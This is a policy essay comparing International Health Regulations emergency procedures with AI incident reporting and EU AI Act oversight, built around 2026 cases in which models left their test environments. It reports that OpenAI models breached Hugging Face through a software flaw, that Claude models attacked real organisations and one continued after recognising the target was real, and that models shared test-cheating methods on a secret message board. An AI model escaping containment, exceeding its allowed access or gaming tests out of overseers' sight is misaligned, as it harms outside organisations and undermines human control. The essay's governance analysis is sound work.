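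Anthropic sets the threshold, holds the evidence, makes the forecast and decides whether it has met the threshold, whereas the IHR divide these roles. Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast based on the company's unpublished data. The company could err in either direction, since meeting the threshold may bring costly precautions but also suggests to investors that its models are improving quickly. The legal risk of misleading investors in a securities filing gives it a reason for care, but investors cannot test the forecast any better than regulators can.

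### Proposals for an international body

No treaty lets an international organisation declare an AI emergency. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training through compute thresholds, which inspectors would verify partly by tracking AI chips. The drafters accept that new training methods could make the limits less effective.

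Like the IHR's disease list, these thresholds depend on a stated fact, but a case of smallpox triggers a report, while a training run above the limit would break the agreement. A body enforcing such limits would need a way to lower them quickly if a new method made smaller training runs dangerous. The IHR offer little guidance on this because the Director-General cannot add a disease to the list.

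Other proposals concern incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers had proposed reporting systems with different and sometimes conflicting aims. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, though California passed a reporting law for developers of the most advanced models that September. In November 2026, EU officials were considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

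Few proposals for AI institutions draw on the IHR or the PHEIC by name. Such proposals more often take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or aviation safety as a model. This is surprising, because the IHR are one of the few systems that regularly require an international official to decide whether a new and poorly understood event is an emergency.

### The models that left their test environments

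In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed an incident that resembles a disease outbreak more closely than a training run does. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a security incident. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities and called the incident "unprecedented", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

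OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

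The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. As with Ebola in 2026, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the problem. The first incident went unrecognised for three months, and notification followed about three days after recognition.

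### The incidents put through a two-of-four rule

The following example is the author's own illustration, since no law applies such a rule to AI. Suppose that companies had to report an event to a regulator within 24 hours of assessing it if they answered yes to at least two of these questions, which adapt those in Annex 2:

1. Could the event cause serious harm?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Could it affect organisations in other countries?
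4. Is it likely to lead governments to restrict the model or the company?

| Question | OpenAI, on the facts public by 21 July | Anthropic, on the facts it had by 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes: the models broke into a platform that many developers rely on | Arguable: they obtained real credentials and data, but at only three organisations |
| Unusual or unexpected | Yes: OpenAI called it unprecedented | Yes: nobody at Anthropic knew that the models could reach the internet |
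| Other countries | Yes: the platform has users worldwide | Yes: the models were on the open internet |
| Restrictions | Unclear: there was no close precedent | Unclear: few outsiders knew |

Both companies would have had to report. If Anthropic had finished its assessment on 24 July, its deadline would have been 25 July, so the rule would have brought its warning forward by only a couple of days.

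The example also shows two weaknesses in the adapted questions. Almost anything that happens online could affect other countries, so the answer to the third question is nearly always yes, and one more yes is enough to require a report. For example, an online shop's chatbot might reveal one customer's order to another. This is neither serious nor unusual, but the shop sells abroad, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023 partly because of a data leak, so a cautious official could answer yes to the third and fourth questions. The rule would probably flag an even larger share of harmless events than the original four questions did in Edelstein's study.

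A better third question would be whether the same fault is likely to exist at other companies or in other copies of the model. The chatbot's mistake might not count under that wording, but OpenAI's incident clearly would, since Anthropic found similar incidents within days of looking.

The other weakness is that an event stops being unusual once it becomes common. If several companies report such incidents, an official could reasonably call the next one expected, much as some focal points in the 2009 survey had reason to do with drug-resistant bacteria. Yet a danger that is becoming more frequent is a reason for more reports. A single-case rule avoids this problem. If companies had to report every instance in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, both would have had to report, however many similar cases there had been.

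### Automatic reporting without a laboratory test

The International Health Regulations require countries to report a single case of any of four listed diseases, a rule that led China to report even a man with a runny nose. A laboratory test can confirm each of those diseases, but no test can confirm that an AI company has lost control of a model.

The July incidents show how much the labels can differ. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* calls them "loss-of-control incidents". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

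If a rule required companies to report every "loss of control", they could argue that a given event was something else. A list of reportable events would work better if it named acts that computer logs record, such as entering an outside system without permission or copying a model's weights (the values that determine how it behaves) to another machine. Investigators could determine the cause later.

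Logs of AI tests reveal an incident only if someone reviews them. Doctors, laboratories, border officials and other governments can all detect a disease, but often only the AI company has full records of its internal tests. The six runs that Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500 it reviewed, and it looked for them only after a competitor's disclosure. A duty to report would not have led to a report in April unless the company also had a duty to search. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes a similar delay at OpenAI, whose staff did not notice for weeks that models had set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating on tests.

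Hugging Face's report shows that a victim can sometimes report an incident, as another country can under the IHR. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, so regulators cannot rely on victims to report them. An independent reviewer could do some of the work that reference laboratories do in health. Anthropic said it was in discussions with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts.

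### Reporting without a separate declaration

A report under the AI Act has much the same status as a notification under the IHR. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

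But the Act gives nobody the task of deciding, after a report, whether to declare an emergency that other countries and companies should act on. The AI Office also enforces the rules, and the Commission can fine companies, while WHO cannot punish a government. Fines give the duty to report more force than the IHR's deadlines have, but they make honest reporting riskier for companies.

Uganda reported openly in May 2026 and faced entry bans within days. AI companies can see a similar pattern. By late November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both. These are reasonable responses to serious security failures, but a company that has not searched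 its records has nothing to disclose and will get fewer questions. Regulators would therefore need to require searches or be more lenient with companies that come forward.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and one of the three Claude models was an internal research model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report its incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Maarten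 Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.

The IHR cover unexpected events whatever their origin. An AI rule could likewise cover any model that reaches systems outside the company that built it, whether or not the company sells it.

### Measuring severity

Like the influenza phases of 2009, training compute is a poor guide to severity, since it measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly the harm the model could do. Annex XIII comes closer because it includes test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

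Severity may be harder to measure for AI than for influenza. In 2009 doctors could study patients in Mexican hospitals and revise their estimates within months. With AI, a dangerous ability may become apparent only when someone uses it. The AI Act acknowledges that a model's full capabilities may be better understood only after its release.

Past harm can also be a poor guide to how serious an incident is. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data, fewer than many ordinary data breaches expose. The incident was alarming because the model, while trying to complete a test, attacked a real company and carried on after recognising that its target was real. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or major damage to property, so it could leave out a near miss. The IHR's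 "may constitute" wording is better here, because it can require notification of an event before anyone has fallen ill.

AI regulators could score severity in parts, as WHO now does for influenza. One score would measure the damage an incident has done, and another the damage the same behaviour could do in a more capable model. Anthropic's incident would score low on the first and much higher on the second.

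### What an alarm should set off

The influenza contracts of 2009 and the World Bank's pandemic bonds both tied a costly decision to a single word or formula. AI rules could repeat the mistake if, for example, a treaty required every country to shut down certain AI systems once an official used the word "emergency". The official might then hesitate to use the word even when the evidence was strong.

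The AI Act's classification also automatically gives the company continuing duties to manage risk, but a mistake is easier to correct because the company can contest the classification. If the model was designated by a Commission decision, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

The health record is a weaker guide to actions that must happen quickly, because AI can do damage much faster than a virus. In one of Anthropic's incidents, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, before anyone knew there was a problem, so waiting for an official to confirm the danger would have been useless.

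There is a good case for making small, reversible steps automatic, such as pausing a test or cutting the test environment's internet connection. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and a false alarm would have caused some delay. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks depend on could itself cause harm, so officials should decide that case by case, much as Gavi's committee decides how much to spend after a PHEIC.

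### Acting before the experts meet

The European Commission can already designate a model on its own initiative without waiting for the scientific panel, the same freedom Tedros used over Ebola in May 2026. The panel was slow to meet over the AI incidents, partly because the Commission had appointed its experts only in June and the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August. The Commission lists the panel's special meeting on loss of control for 9 October 2026, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

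Delay matters more when the subject is changing. The Ebola virus that the committee discussed in August 2026 was the same species as in May, but an AI company may have replaced its model by the time experts have studied it. In Anthropic's incidents, which involved three models of different ages, the oldest continued its attack after recognising that it was on a real system, while the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but a panel that had drawn its conclusions from the oldest model could have given poor advice about the newest.

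The panel's voting rule could add to the delay, since at least 31 experts must support an alert. The EU's rules allow the panel to adopt more specific procedures, so a small group could prepare urgent alerts for a quick vote by the full panel. The Commission could also act first and then ask the panel to review its decision, as Tedros did. That would face the same objection raised against him, that experts find it harder to disagree once a decision is public.

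A quick decision is of limited use if the decision-maker lacks authority. WHO can ask almost any government to verify a report within 24 hours. The AI Office enforces EU law, which applies to foreign companies mainly because they do business in the EU. No AI body can ask the United States and China to confirm what happened inside a laboratory on their territory. WHO's authority is also limited, since several countries imposed travel bans over Ebola against its advice. An AI body would start without the working relationships that WHO has built with health ministries over decades.

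### The case for fixed lines and the case for judgment

Supporters of a compute line can point to practical advantages that a disease list lacks. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, so the rule can apply before a model exists. A regulator could check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the training run without knowing how the model behaves. Companies also know in advance which side of the line they will be on, and Bertuzzi notes that this legal predictability is part of why the line is hard to update. The health record supports using such lines to trigger a notification, as with avian influenza, but gives more reason for caution when they trigger a large payment or purchase.

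The argument for expert judgment is that a list covers only what its drafters thought of. Before 2026, few lawmakers would have thought to list a secret message board on which models shared ways to cheat, but an expert could have recognised its importance without a rule. The European Commission has also avoided one of WHO's mistakes by publishing the panel members' names and declarations of interests. WHO kept the names of its influenza advisers secret until the 2009 pandemic was over.

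Experts may nevertheless disagree, as the COVID-19 committee did. AI experts have less to guide them, with few past emergencies for comparison and no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. They also depend on the companies for evidence. After the special meeting in October, the panel helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because much of the information it needed was in the companies' own records.
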